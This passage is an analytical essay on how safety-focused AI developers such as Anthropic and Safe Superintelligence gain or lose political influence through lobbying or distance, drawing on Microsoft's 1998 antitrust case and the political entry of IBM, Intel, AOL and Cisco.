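# Public Engagement or Quiet Distance: How Safety-Focused AI Developers Gain and Lose Political Influence

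## The choice between public engagement, private lobbying and distance

Some of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence also warn that it could cause a catastrophe through biological weapons, large cyberattacks or AI systems that escape their developers' control. These safety-focused developers give reducing such dangers as a main reason for existing. They cannot deal with the dangers alone, because rivals choose their own precautions, legislatures write the rules, and government agencies decide how they use AI. They therefore need a way of handling politics, and the question is whether they shape outcomes better by engaging government early and in public or by keeping their distance.

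Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested the question most. Former OpenAI employees, including siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. In a passage quoted by the law and security site Lawfare, the company calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the field to developers who care less about safety. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. Its stated mission is to ensure that AI able to outdo people at most economically valuable work benefits all of humanity. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, built around a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two partners in 2024 to build a single product, a safe superintelligence. According to Globes' *SSI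 could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), the company had raised $7 billion by August 2026 and had not yet unveiled anything.

### Contact and publicity

A company decides separately whether to deal with officials and whether to state its positions where voters and rivals can see them, which gives it four possible approaches. Discussions of "engagement" usually treat these two decisions as one.

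| Posture | Contact with officials | Publicity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public engagement | Yes | Yes | Anthropic in June 2026, publishing its proposals for a federal law while it pressed them on lawmakers |
| Private lobbying | Yes | Little | Anthropic in October 2026, circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress |
| Public warnings without lobbying | Little | Yes | The one-sentence statement of May 2023 that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war |
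| Quiet distance | Little | Little | Safe Superintelligence |

Public engagement, private lobbying and distance describe a company's conduct at a given time, and a company can move between them. On June 10, 2026, Anthropic publicly called for independent safety tests of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026), and published its full plan as *Advanced AI Framework*. On October 16, Politico reported that the company's representatives had "quietly pitched" lawmakers a draft bill. Anthropic responded that the bill represented proposals it had been advocating with federal and state lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

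Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic made its position public without releasing its draft wording. The wording matters because it determines how much harm officials must foresee before they may block a model. Anthropic's draft set the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

The third row is the hardest to fill with a company. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement, which asked for no particular law, but all three firms also lobbied. Safe Superintelligence fits the fourth row more neatly. The company says on its website that it will "scale in peace", and the site does not discuss laws or governments.

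### How companies reach lawmakers in the United States

Private lobbying in the United States is only partly private. Lobbying means paying people to put a case to officials, and most of the money goes into advising officials and drafting proposals for legislation, as *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* explains. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires firms to report every quarter how much they spent, on what subjects, and which chambers and agencies they approached. They do not have to name the lawmakers they met or state what they asked for. Anthropic's filing for early 2026, for instance, shows that it raised Defense Department procurement and "acceptable use policy" with lawmakers, as Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) notes, but not what it wanted done about them.

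Anthropic and OpenAI still spend much less on lobbying than the older technology firms. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, against $7.1 million for Meta. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, spent $13.1 million in 2025, but that total also covers lobbying on copyright, chips and children's online safety, so it does not show how much went to DeepMind's concerns.

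Separate rules apply to election money. A company may not give its own funds to a federal candidate. It may sponsor a political action committee, or PAC, which collects limited donations from staff and gives limited sums to candidates. Since two court rulings in 2010, it may also give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Earle (2026) reported in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic had made two donations totalling $40 million to the super PAC Public First Action. That is about eleven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Leading the Future, a rival group with links to OpenAI, has spent against a candidate whom Anthropic's side backed.

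Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability, but several states have acted on their own. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all centre on transparency, requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Congress could override such laws through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

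How much state law Congress should override is among the main fights in AI policy. The White House wants Congress to bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general powers over fraud, consumer protection and child safety, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a bipartisan House draft would suspend state laws for three years. In its framework, Anthropic (2026) accepts preemption only alongside a strong federal law, and only for the specific functions that law takes over, such as catastrophic-risk testing.

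A company that helps pass a federal safety law lowers the safety standard if the law preempts stronger state laws.

Congressional offices have small staffs and often ask companies, unions and campaign groups for draft wording, which they may use in full, in part or not at all. In December 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that his company had written its legislative text after some offices asked for it. He added that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its brief, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a lawmaker requested a company's draft, because the text looks the same either way.

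### Early or late

A company can also choose when to start engaging with Washington. It can do so before any court, agency or legislator has reason to act against it, or wait until it faces a threat, as Microsoft largely did before its antitrust case.

By this measure, Anthropic started early. It began lobbying in 2023 and spent $210,000 that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Its spending rose most steeply later, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, when it was fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. The industry shows a similar pattern. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found a spike in the third quarter of 2026, when AI firms faced criticism from both parties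 and the prospect of tighter regulation.

Firms in trouble spend more on lobbying, so a plain comparison of spending with results will make lobbying look useless or even harmful. Any fair test has to account for the position each firm was in before it started spending.

### What counts as influence

Influence here means counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the company's action. The outcomes that count are the content of laws, the conduct of rival developers, and how governments use AI. Access and fame may help a company gain influence but do not count as influence themselves, since an executive can meet every committee chair without changing the law. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) warned in April that the sweeping proposals of Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman might come to nothing in a Congress with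 a history of getting stuck on technology policy.

This definition is hard to apply. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass the three state transparency laws and that its peers are coming round to positions it has advocated for years. That counts as influence only if the laws would have failed or been weaker without Anthropic, and if the peers moved because of it. But Amodei also offers a rival explanation: evidence of AI's power and risks has become undeniable in recent months, above all through Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that exposed serious cybersecurity risks, and many policymakers are now more open to acting. If this evidence changed minds, the years of advocacy may have added little. Since Anthropic built the model, however, it may have had more influence through its product than through its lobbying.

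Counterfactual influence can also be negative, as when a campaign provokes a stronger counter-campaign and leaves its sponsor worse off than silence would have. A company can also gain influence in one place and lose it in another, for example by winning a state law but losing influence with the federal agencies that buy AI. Even a firm that never speaks to a legislator has some influence, because the researchers it hires and the systems it eventually releases affect its rivals.

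### The case for engagement

Those who favour early, public engagement worry that AI advances faster than legislation. Congress can take several years to act, Amodei argues, and in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". On this view, a company that waits until everyone can see the danger has waited too long. In his account, Anthropic first asked for modest measures, such as disclosure rules and limits on chip exports, because they kept options open and would show policymakers what was coming. It called for binding tests later, once the risks were clearer.

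Anthropic's *Policy* page gives two further reasons. First, the company has a "front-row seat" to a technology whose consequences have not yet reached public debate, so it knows things that officials need. Second, only governments can make rules for the whole industry with the force of law. A developer's voluntary precautions do not bind its competitors, and if it loses customers because of them, those customers may go to a less careful company.

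Lawmakers will also hear from companies like Meta, which alone spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, whether or not safety-focused developers engage with them. Building frontier AI is another way to seek influence. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes Anthropic's long-standing belief that leading on AI earns it a seat at the table in Washington, which it can use to argue for adequate rules. Hashim thinks the draft bill betrayed that reasoning, but the reasoning itself is coherent.

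A company that publishes its position lets voters, scientists and rivals check what it is asking for and hold it to that later. It can also address the states and the public when Congress stalls. In Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explained the company's support for SB 53 in those terms, saying that Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but that with little time left "you've got to try some shots that are available to you".

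### The case for distance

The case for distance starts with the drawbacks of engagement. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies in the market must join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them, and that there is some merit in staying insulated until the work is ready. He was talking about commerce, and he also gave the opposing argument, that the world needs to see powerful AI to grasp it. But the same reasoning applies to politics. A company that depends on officials for contracts, permits or goodwill risks losing them by telling officials what they do not want to hear, while one that asks for nothing can speak freely or stay silent.

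Lawmakers may suspect that developers who call for regulation are seeking a commercial advantage. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, said in Earle's report, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." A lawmaker who thinks this way will discount a developer's warning, and may also discount the same warning from independent scientists. On this view, a company that fears its technology helps the case for regulation by leaving the public argument to people with nothing to sell.

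Public campaigning also creates opponents. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that the outcome of a dispute depends on who is drawn into it, and that the losing side has an incentive to draw in more people. A developer that campaigns openly for strict rules gives its rivals a reason to organise and fund opposition, whereas a quieter one might have met no organised resistance.

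Some people who hold this view also think the decisive contribution will be technical. They argue that if a laboratory finds a reliable way to make very powerful AI safe, others may adopt it without a law because they need it too. On this view, the time senior people spend in Washington delays that discovery.

People who think AI developers should keep their distance from politics may still want strict rules, but prefer that scientists, campaigners and officials ask for them instead of the companies whose products would be regulated. Advocates of political involvement reply that the companies hold much of the evidence, so outsiders may learn what to ask for only once the need is urgent.

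## Microsoft before and after the 1998 antitrust suit

People who tell technology companies to get into politics early usually cite Microsoft. The company kept its distance from Washington while it came to dominate personal computing. After the government sued it in 1998, it hired many lobbyists, and in 2001 it got a settlement that many observers thought mild. *The Microsoft Playbook* (2000), by Common Cause, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, describes lawmakers and party officials using the story as a warning to other firms. The events happened in that order, but it is much less clear how far each one caused the next, and a company that takes the story as advice is assuming that they are causally linked.

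### A corner of the sales office

By the end of the 1980s Microsoft had a near-monopoly in operating systems for personal computers and had made a small start in politics. *Political Representation in Concentrated Industries* (Hart, 2003), a study of how five technology firms came to be represented in Washington, D.C., finds that Microsoft hired a consultant there in 1988, testified to Congress the next year and helped found a trade association to fight software piracy. At the end of 1991 it put a full-time government affairs employee at its headquarters. It hired a representative for Washington only in 1995, after what its director of government affairs called "a hard sell" to her superiors.

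Microsoft's Washington lobbying operation began with Jack Krumholtz, a 33-year-old lawyer who had hardly any experience on a congressional or executive staff. According to Fortune's *Microsoft's Capital Offense*, published a few months before the 1998 suit, he started without a secretary in a corner of Microsoft's federal sales office, opposite a suburban shopping mall in Chevy Chase, Maryland. Three years later the operation had three people, one of them an administrator, and was still in the suburbs. "I'm sorry we have to have a Washington presence," Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chief executive, told the Washington Post in 1995.

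According to Hart, Gates believed that IBM had let its long antitrust case distract it from its business, and he meant to avoid the same mistake. Michael Kinsley, a journalist who worked at Microsoft in the late 1990s, recalls in *The Washington lobbying dance* that Gates wanted nothing special from the government and thought that if it left him alone, he could leave it alone.

Microsoft's political giving was tiny for its size. In 1997 its political action committee and other sources spent $61,000. Gates visited Washington, D.C., one day a year with other technology executives, and their schedule was so tight that they ate lunch on the bus between meetings. Fortune reported that the executives considered this thrifty, while lawmakers found it arrogant.

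Microsoft did have some presence in Washington before the suit. According to Common Cause, it reported spending $1.18 million on lobbying in 1996 and $2.12 million in 1997. By early 1998 it had three lobbying firms and a public relations firm on retainer. The lobbyists warned headquarters that its lawyers' overbearing manner was alienating the few allies the company had, and begged it to run an advertising campaign it had already planned. Headquarters rejected both pieces of advice.

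### What the rivals did

Netscape, a start-up whose Navigator was the most popular web browser in 1995, had announced that it would turn the browser into a platform for other companies' programs. These programs would run on any computer that had the browser, whatever its operating system, so customers would have less reason to buy Windows. Microsoft responded by developing its own browser, Internet Explorer, and including it in Windows at no extra charge. It also made deals with computer makers and others that the courts later examined at length.

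Netscape took its complaint to Washington. Its chief executive, Jim Barksdale, had learned lobbying at FedEx and AT&T Wireless, had known the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, at university, and often visited Congress. On June 25, 1997, Senator Conrad Burns of Montana wrote to urge the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, to investigate Microsoft. Five days later Barksdale gave the keynote speech at the opening of a telecommunications centre named after Burns. Senator Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, represented Utah, home of Novell, another software company that had lost to Microsoft.

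Netscape, Sun Microsystems and Oracle also recruited two famous conservatives, the former Senate Republican leader Robert Dole and Robert Bork, a judge whom President Reagan had nominated to the Supreme Court. Republicans controlled Congress at the time and might have been expected to side with a successful business against the Clinton administration. Hart quotes the Wall Street Journal reporter David Bank, who called letting rivals outflank Microsoft on the right "arguably Gates's biggest tactical mistake".

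In October 1997 the Justice Department accused Microsoft of breaking a 1995 consent decree, a court-approved settlement of an earlier case, by requiring computer makers to take Internet Explorer with Windows. On May 18, 1998, the department, 20 states and the District of Columbia filed the main case, charging that Microsoft had used its monopoly in operating systems to violate antitrust law in several ways.

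### From two lobbyists to ten

Microsoft became more politically active at about the time of the May suit. It moved its Washington office downtown and went from two lobbyists to ten, Hart reports. Its contributions to congressional candidates and national parties rose about tenfold between the 1996 and 1998 campaigns, to roughly $1 million, and passed $2.5 million for the 2000 campaign. Its reported lobbying spending rose from about $2 million a year to more than $6 million. The early part of that rise closely followed the legal danger, according to Common Cause's yearly figures.

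| Year | Reported lobbying | The antitrust fight that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $1.18 million | The federal government opens its second investigation of Microsoft |
| 1997 | $2.12 million | The Justice Department sues over the 1995 decree |
| 1998 | $3.74 million | The department and 20 states bring the main case, and the trial begins |
| 1999 | $4.66 million | The trial judge issues findings of fact against Microsoft |

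Microsoft paid for more congressional aides' trips in 1999 than any other company, gave about $1 million in goods and services to each party's 2000 convention, and set up a network of customers, retailers and shareholders who could write to their representatives. It gave money and services worth $184,000 to Senator Burns's telecommunications centre, where Barksdale had spoken in 1997. Common Cause describes Burns as "formerly a Microsoft critic".

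In 1999 Microsoft lobbied Congress to cut the budget of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which was then suing it. Senator Slade Gorton, from Microsoft's home state, led the effort. The effort failed, and even the company's allies criticised it. Hart quotes one senior congressional leadership aide as saying, "That might have been the dumbest political move of the year."

An investigation that Oracle paid for then revealed that Microsoft had been funding think tanks and trade groups that defended it. One of them, the Independent Institute, had run full-page newspaper advertisements carrying a letter in which 240 professors criticised antitrust enforcement. Microsoft had paid $153,000 for the advertisements without the professors' knowledge.

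Microsoft's political spending did not sway the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson. In the week before his ruling of April 3, 2000, Microsoft and its executives gave the national parties $286,542, more than they had given to parties and federal candidates combined from 1989 to 1996. Jackson ruled against the company and in June ordered its breakup. One of his reasons was that Microsoft had "proved untrustworthy in the past".

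### Why the government sued

The usual lesson drawn from the lawsuit is that a company with good lobbyists and well-placed donations could have called on powerful friends to stop or soften it. Common Cause describes this lesson in order to condemn it. Its president, Scott Harshbarger, called the message a "legal shakedown", and Kinsley called it a "protection racket". Both thought the lesson described a corrupt system, but the lesson could still be true, so it needs to be checked against the dates.

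The first federal investigation of Microsoft opened in 1990, when officials feared that Microsoft and IBM would jointly monopolise operating systems (Schmalensee 2002, *Lessons from the Microsoft Case*). That investigation ended in the 1995 decree, and a second one, which led to the 1998 suit, began in 1996. Senator Burns wrote his letter in 1997, and Dole was still assembling his coalition in early 1998, so the public campaign by Microsoft's rivals cannot have started the investigation. It may have encouraged officials to bring the bigger case, and it probably made Republicans in Congress slower to defend the company.

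Less visible lobbying by rivals probably mattered earlier. Schmalensee, an MIT economist who was Microsoft's expert witness at the trial, thinks competitors played an important part in convincing the Antitrust Division that somebody had to restrain the company. He says enforcers know that most complaints from rivals are self-serving but cannot easily judge claims about unfamiliar technology, which gives an advantage to a small firm with a better public image. Netscape's founders seemed pleasant and young, while Microsoft had a reputation for arrogance. Schmalensee was defending his own side, but few dispute his claim about who complained, and Hart also finds that the competitors went to Washington first.

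Yet the courts largely agreed with the complaint. On June 28, 2001, a unanimous federal appeals court upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems. The company's lobbying and Gates's visits to Washington should not have mattered to the judges. Melamed and Rubinfeld (2007), in *U.S. v. Microsoft*, argue that the case revived the part of US antitrust law that forbids monopolisation. Both had been senior officials in the Antitrust Division under Clinton, so they were hardly neutral either, but the unanimous ruling supports their view that the department had a case.

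The argument for an early Washington presence depends on agencies' freedom to decline even sound cases. The years after 1998 offer a rough test of whether a better-connected Microsoft could have talked the Justice Department out of suing, because by then the company had the connections this argument recommends. The House majority leader, Dick Armey, said that he would rather break up the Justice Department than Microsoft. Robert Torricelli, who ran the Senate Democrats' campaign committee, wrote to the attorney general urging a settlement. Their support had little effect on the department, which continued the case, asked for a breakup and won one.

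The test is inconclusive, because officials find it easier to drop an investigation quietly than to abandon a trial they are winning, and contacts made in 1993 might have helped Microsoft more than contacts made in 1999. But the rivals would have gone to Washington whether or not Microsoft had a proper office there, because they were losing in the market and government was the other place to fight. Netscape fits Schattschneider's account of the losing side, which has reason to widen the scope of conflict. A stronger Microsoft presence could have changed only how officials received the rivals.

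Even Schmalensee does not think that meeting officials would have been enough. He advises leading technology firms to "woo enforcers", but also to court allies, be careful what they write in email and consider competing less hard against small or politically connected firms. He dislikes the last recommendation, which would change how a company does business, because consumers lose when a leading firm holds back. On the evidence, Microsoft's conduct gave the government a case, and its rivals brought complaints and added urgency. Its neglect of Washington probably made its position somewhat worse.

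### Who won the settlement

The appeals court upheld the central finding but reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise the browser market. It also threw out the breakup order and sent back for a new trial the claim that the company had illegally tied its browser to Windows, which the government chose not to retry. In September 2001 a new trial judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, ordered both sides into intensive talks, and on November 6 the Justice Department, by then under President George W. Bush, filed a settlement. The settlement kept Microsoft whole but limited its contracts and required it to disclose technical information that other companies needed to make their software work with Windows.

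Hart calls the settlement the "richest dividend" of Microsoft's political spending, but his account doesn't mention the appeals ruling. He describes his case histories as a way of generating hypotheses, and this one can't support much more than a hypothesis.

Microsoft's opponents tried to prove the connection in court. Congress had passed the Tunney Act in 1974 after a scandal over a company's pledge of money while the government was settling antitrust cases against it. The act requires a judge to decide whether an antitrust settlement is in the public interest, and the company to disclose its contacts with federal officials about the deal. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had opposed Microsoft since the earlier case, commissioned a declaration from Edward Roeder, a journalist who tracked political money. According to CCIA's *Microsoft/DOJ Settlement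 Clouded by Unprecedented Lobbying* (2002), Roeder found "political influence peddling in many ways unprecedented in modern political history". He based this on his observations that Microsoft's political effort began when the government sued, kept growing, and was out of all proportion to that of other technology firms.

Both observations are true, but neither is strong evidence about the settlement, since firms in trouble spend more on lobbying whether or not it works. Relpromax Antitrust (2002), in another filing against the deal, put Microsoft's totals at $6.8 million in federal contributions from 1997 to July 2001 and $17.6 million in lobbying to June 2001. These sums show that Microsoft tried hard to influence officials, but not whether it succeeded.

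In its *Response of the United States to Public Comments* (2002), the U.S. Department of Justice said that critics had offered speculation and no evidence of corruption. It said it settled because the appeals court had narrowed Microsoft's liability and cast serious doubt on a breakup, nine states had independently joined the deal, and a settlement would take effect without years of further appeals.

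The first of these is the strongest. The second is weaker than it sounds, since a state that refused to settle would have had to continue the case without the federal government. Still, New York signed the settlement, and its attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, was a Democrat with no obvious reason to help the Bush administration.

The critics had a stronger case on secrecy. Charles Rule, who had headed the Antitrust Division in the late 1980s, registered as a Microsoft lobbyist in July 1998 and was one of the company's main negotiators in the autumn of 2001. Nine days after the settlement reached the court, Microsoft made him a counsel of record, a lawyer formally appearing in the case. The Tunney Act does not require disclosure of such a lawyer's private talks with the Justice Department. Relpromax argued that Microsoft could not hide earlier conversations by changing his title afterwards.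 Rule described his part in the negotiations to a Senate committee that December, but what he had said in them stayed private.

Relpromax also cited a phone call before dawn on October 9, 2001. In it, an aide to the attorney general, who had recused himself from Microsoft matters, complained to a rival's lobbyist that the rival was supporting the states' hiring of outside counsel. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Sues U.S., Microsoft for Failure to Comply with Tunney Act* objected that Microsoft had disclosed no contacts on Capitol Hill, though the press had reported many. Kollar-Kotelly later held that both sides had complied with the Act's procedures.

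These complaints justify suspicion, but they do not show that anyone in the department changed a term because of lobbying. Roeder and Relpromax had spending totals, suggestive timing and gaps in disclosure. There is direct testimony, however, about the recent settlement over Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks. The *Comments of Former Professional Employees of the Antitrust Division* records that the Division's second-ranking official, whom the department had fired for insubordination, said his superiors "perverted justice".

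The most persuasive argument against the settlement came from its own terms. CCIA's *Comments Of Computer & Communications Industry Association* noted that no judge had ever before reviewed a Tunney Act settlement reached after an appeals court had affirmed the defendant's guilt. The Justice Department had already won on the main charge, so fear of losing could not explain a weak remedy. CCIA thought this one was very weak. The settlement let Microsoft decide in its "sole discretion" what counted as a Windows operating system product, and most of the company's obligations depended on that term. The appeals ruling explains why the government gave up the breakup, but not why it accepted that clause.

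The litigation that followed suggests that influence did not decide the outcome. Nine states and the District of Columbia refused the deal and asked for much tougher terms, and Kollar-Kotelly held a 32-day trial on their proposals. Judges defer to the Justice Department when they review a federal settlement, so her approval of the deal in November 2002 proves little. She owed the department no such deference in the holdout states' case, yet she still ordered a remedy close to the settlement. Microsoft's *Legal Newsroom Archive* records that the appeals court affirmed the outcome on June 30, 2004. Since a judge whom nobody could lobby ordered much the same remedy, Microsoft's lobbying probably did little to improve the final terms, though it may have saved the company time.

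The change of administration is a separate possible explanation. Common Cause had predicted in 2000 that a new president's appointees might press for a settlement, and Gates had said that a Republican administration would be "helpful". Schmalensee describes the Clinton officials as unusually confident that they could improve technology markets, so their successors may have been less willing to pursue the case. Microsoft did not put those successors in office. It split its 1999–2000 giving 55 to 45 between Republicans and Democrats, and it employed people close to both Bush and Al Gore. It would have had allies in either White House, though Gore's antitrust officials might have been less sympathetic.

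My reading of the order of importance would therefore be the appeals ruling first, the election second and lobbying a distant third.

### What a safety-focused developer can take from it

Microsoft was defending itself and wanted the government to do less, so it could count any softening of the case as a success. A safety-focused developer that asks for binding rules wants the government to do more, to its competitors as well as itself, and nothing in Microsoft's record shows whether lobbying can achieve that. A company could copy Microsoft's recovery exactly, including the downtown office and the friendly meetings with party leaders, and protect itself from prosecutors without making the industry any more careful.

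Netscape and its allies are a closer comparison because they asked the government to act. They succeeded despite their obvious commercial motive. Officials did not have to trust them, because the Justice Department could demand Microsoft's emails and contracts, and a court could test the claims under an 1890 antitrust law. An AI developer that warns Congress about frontier models has no equivalent federal law to invoke, and it needs both houses and the president to enact one.

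The rivals' success also came late. AOL bought Netscape in 1999, before any judgment, and by January 2002 Microsoft had 91% of the browser market, according to CCIA. Schmalensee points out that a remedy available in mid-2002 at the earliest dealt largely with the design of a product from 1994 and 1995. Melamed and Rubinfeld think the case proved that the government can litigate against a fast-moving industry "in a timely fashion". Four years from complaint to remedy is quick for an antitrust case of that size, but it was far too slow for Netscape. That delay is one of the better arguments for seeking AI rules in advance instead of relying on officials to correct a dangerous developer after the event.

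Public involvement in the dispute also grew. The 1994 settlement with Microsoft drew five public comments. The 2001 settlement drew 32,329, the most in the history of the Tunney Act, after groups on both sides urged their supporters to write in. The U.S. Department of Justice counted roughly 12,500 against and 10,000 in favour, while CCIA (2002) put the opposition at more than 15,000. Microsoft's network of supporters and its rivals' campaign had both helped widen the dispute, which suggests that a company that starts a public fight should expect its opponents to mobilize supporters too.

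Some lessons from Microsoft's conduct apply to safety-focused AI developers, particularly when they are under attack, as Anthropic was in its dispute with the Pentagon. Microsoft's lobbyists were of little use because its executives dismissed their sound warnings. Its attempt to cut its prosecutor's budget lost it goodwill and gained nothing. Its hidden payments to think tanks were exposed because a competitor had reason to look for them, and AI companies have competitors with just as much reason and more money. A firm that asks the public to believe its warnings would suffer more from such a discovery than Microsoft did, since few people had relied on Microsoft's word.

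Gates's original policy of keeping away from Washington also had some benefits. It let him concentrate on the business for more than a decade, during which Microsoft became the dominant company in its field. In June 1998 he told Fortune that, until that year, the antitrust matter had not taken up a measurable amount of his time. In Kinsley's account, the suit then distracted the company for several crucial years and made it more cautious than its rivals had to be. Keeping away did Microsoft little harm until someone powerful had a grievance against it, but became damaging soon afterwards. Safe Superintelligence is still in the earlier position, because it has no product on the market and so few competitors to injure.

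## Early and late entry by IBM, Intel, Cisco, AOL and Google

We cannot tell from Microsoft's history alone whether a company gains by entering politics early, because we don't know how the 1990s would have gone if Bill Gates had liked Washington. Comparing other technology companies helps a little, since they entered at different stages and for different reasons. Hart studied Microsoft alongside IBM, Intel, the network equipment maker Cisco and the internet provider America Online (AOL), tracing each company from its founding to the end of 2000 through public documents, archives and interviews.

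Hart calls the cases "heuristic", the political scientist Harry Eckstein's term for cases that generate hypotheses, which other researchers can test on many firms. He does not offer the five companies as a representative sample, because all of them dominated a market at some point and drew the attention of antitrust officials.

### Who goes to government first

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that industries with a few large firms organise politically more easily than those with many small ones. A tariff or tax break helps every firm in an industry, including those that spent nothing on lobbying for it. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Among thousands of farmers, free riding can prevent a lobby from forming. Three big carmakers can see who isn't contributing, and each gains enough from a favourable policy to justify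 the cost of lobbying.

Statistical tests have supported Olson less often than his fame suggests. In the best of those that Hart reviews, published in 1994, Kevin Grier, Michael Munger and Brian Roberts found that concentration raised an industry's political activity until the four largest firms held 70% of the market, then lowered it. They measured political activity by contributions from political action committees. That measure leaves out the political activity of IBM, which never had such a committee but by the late 1980s employed nearly a hundred people to work on public policy.

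Other results depend on whether researchers look at firms or at trade associations. *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (2005) notes "poor empirical support" for Olson among individual firms, which are more politically active than his theory predicts. Drope and Hansen's *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups* finds that more concentrated industries are more likely to have politically active associations. These findings are compatible because Olson wrote about joint action, which is what associations exist for, whereas a single firm often lobbies for something it won't have to share, such as a government contract.

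Hart found that in concentrated industries, weaker firms often turn to politics first, to challenge the market leader, which Olson had not predicted. IBM's competitors in the 1960s and Microsoft's in the 1990s took their complaints to Washington before the leaders did, which extended the conflict from the market to the government. The market leaders followed, mainly to defend what they had. Hart attributes their late entry to the limited attention of senior executives, who notice political threats more readily than political opportunities.

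Apart from Microsoft, the companies in his study entered politics as follows.

| Company | Trigger | Entry | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Rivals lobbied the Justice Department, which sued in January 1969 | Washington office in 1975 | Large in-house staff, no campaign money | Wide policy expertise and a reputation for fairness |
| Intel | Japanese competition in memory chips | First testimony in 1973, Washington office in 1986 | Trade association, with Intel's co-founder as spokesman | A trade agreement with Japan and federal research money |
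| AOL | A bill against offensive content online, and a planned Microsoft rival | First government affairs manager in early 1995 | Public campaign against the bill, quiet complaints about Microsoft | Congress passed the bill, and the Supreme Court overturned it |
| Cisco | Lawsuits by shareholders against technology firms | July 1997 to May 1998 | Small office and a very active chief executive | Access to leaders of both parties |

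IBM had political connections long before it had a Washington office. Thomas Watson senior, who built the company, befriended President Franklin Roosevelt. His son Thomas was even closer to President Kennedy, while another son, Dick, handled relations with the Republicans. The younger Thomas Watson hired a political consultant only after IBM faced an antitrust threat, and only after being assured that the man was not a "lobbyist". Even then, the company was slow to take the suit seriously. The managers who succeeded him opened the Washington office after unions, civil rights groups and antiwar activists had also begun to press the company. The government dropped the antitrust case in 1982, thirteen years after filing it.

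In the 1970s and early 1980s, Intel was one of several American firms that feared Japanese chipmakers would destroy them. Their chief executives worked within a few miles of one another and, by one account, founded their trade association over lunch in Palo Alto. In 1983 Intel hired Michael Maibach, chiefly to put Robert Noyce, its charismatic co-founder, in front of officials. The campaign won matching federal funds for Sematech, a research consortium, and an agreement that managed chip imports for most of a decade. Of the companies Hart describes, Intel is the clearest example of one that asked the government for something large and got it. But Intel asked for help, and a company that asks for restrictions on its own industry has a harder case to make.

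AOL ran a private campaign and a public one at about the same time. Gates had promised to buy or "bury" the company, and AOL worked largely behind the scenes to persuade antitrust investigators that Microsoft should not bundle its online service with Windows. AOL openly fought the Communications Decency Act alongside civil liberties groups, because the act threatened to make internet providers liable for offensive material. It lost in Congress in 1996 and won in the Supreme Court in June 1997. The private campaign's effect is also hard to judge, because Microsoft's service flopped at launch.

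AOL then tried and failed to create a body that could "speak for the Internet". Other firms could not agree on priorities and seem to have distrusted the market leader. A safety-focused developer that offers to speak for its industry should expect the same reaction.

Cisco came closest to entering early by choice. In 1996 it joined other Silicon Valley firms against Proposition 211, a California ballot measure that would have made it easier for shareholders to sue companies with volatile share prices. Such suits were little more than a nuisance to Cisco, but its chief executive, John Chambers, concluded "that government could hurt you". Its general counsel visited other companies to learn how they dealt with government, on what he called a "stupid tour". Within a year or so Cisco had hired a consultant, opened an office and sent witnesses to testify before Congress.

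Cisco also kept its operation small. Its reported lobbying in 1999 and 2000 was less than a fifth of Intel's and a twentieth of Microsoft's, although its revenue in 2000 was not far below Microsoft's. The rest of its political effort came from its chief executive, John Chambers. He and his wife gave nearly $600,000 to federal candidates and parties in the 2000 campaign, and a fundraiser at their home brought in an estimated $4 million for George W. Bush. In 1998 the Clinton White House had invited him to give a keynote speech, even though he was openly Republican. Chambers had excellent access, but Hart does not identify a law or ruling that changed because of it.

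### The statesman role

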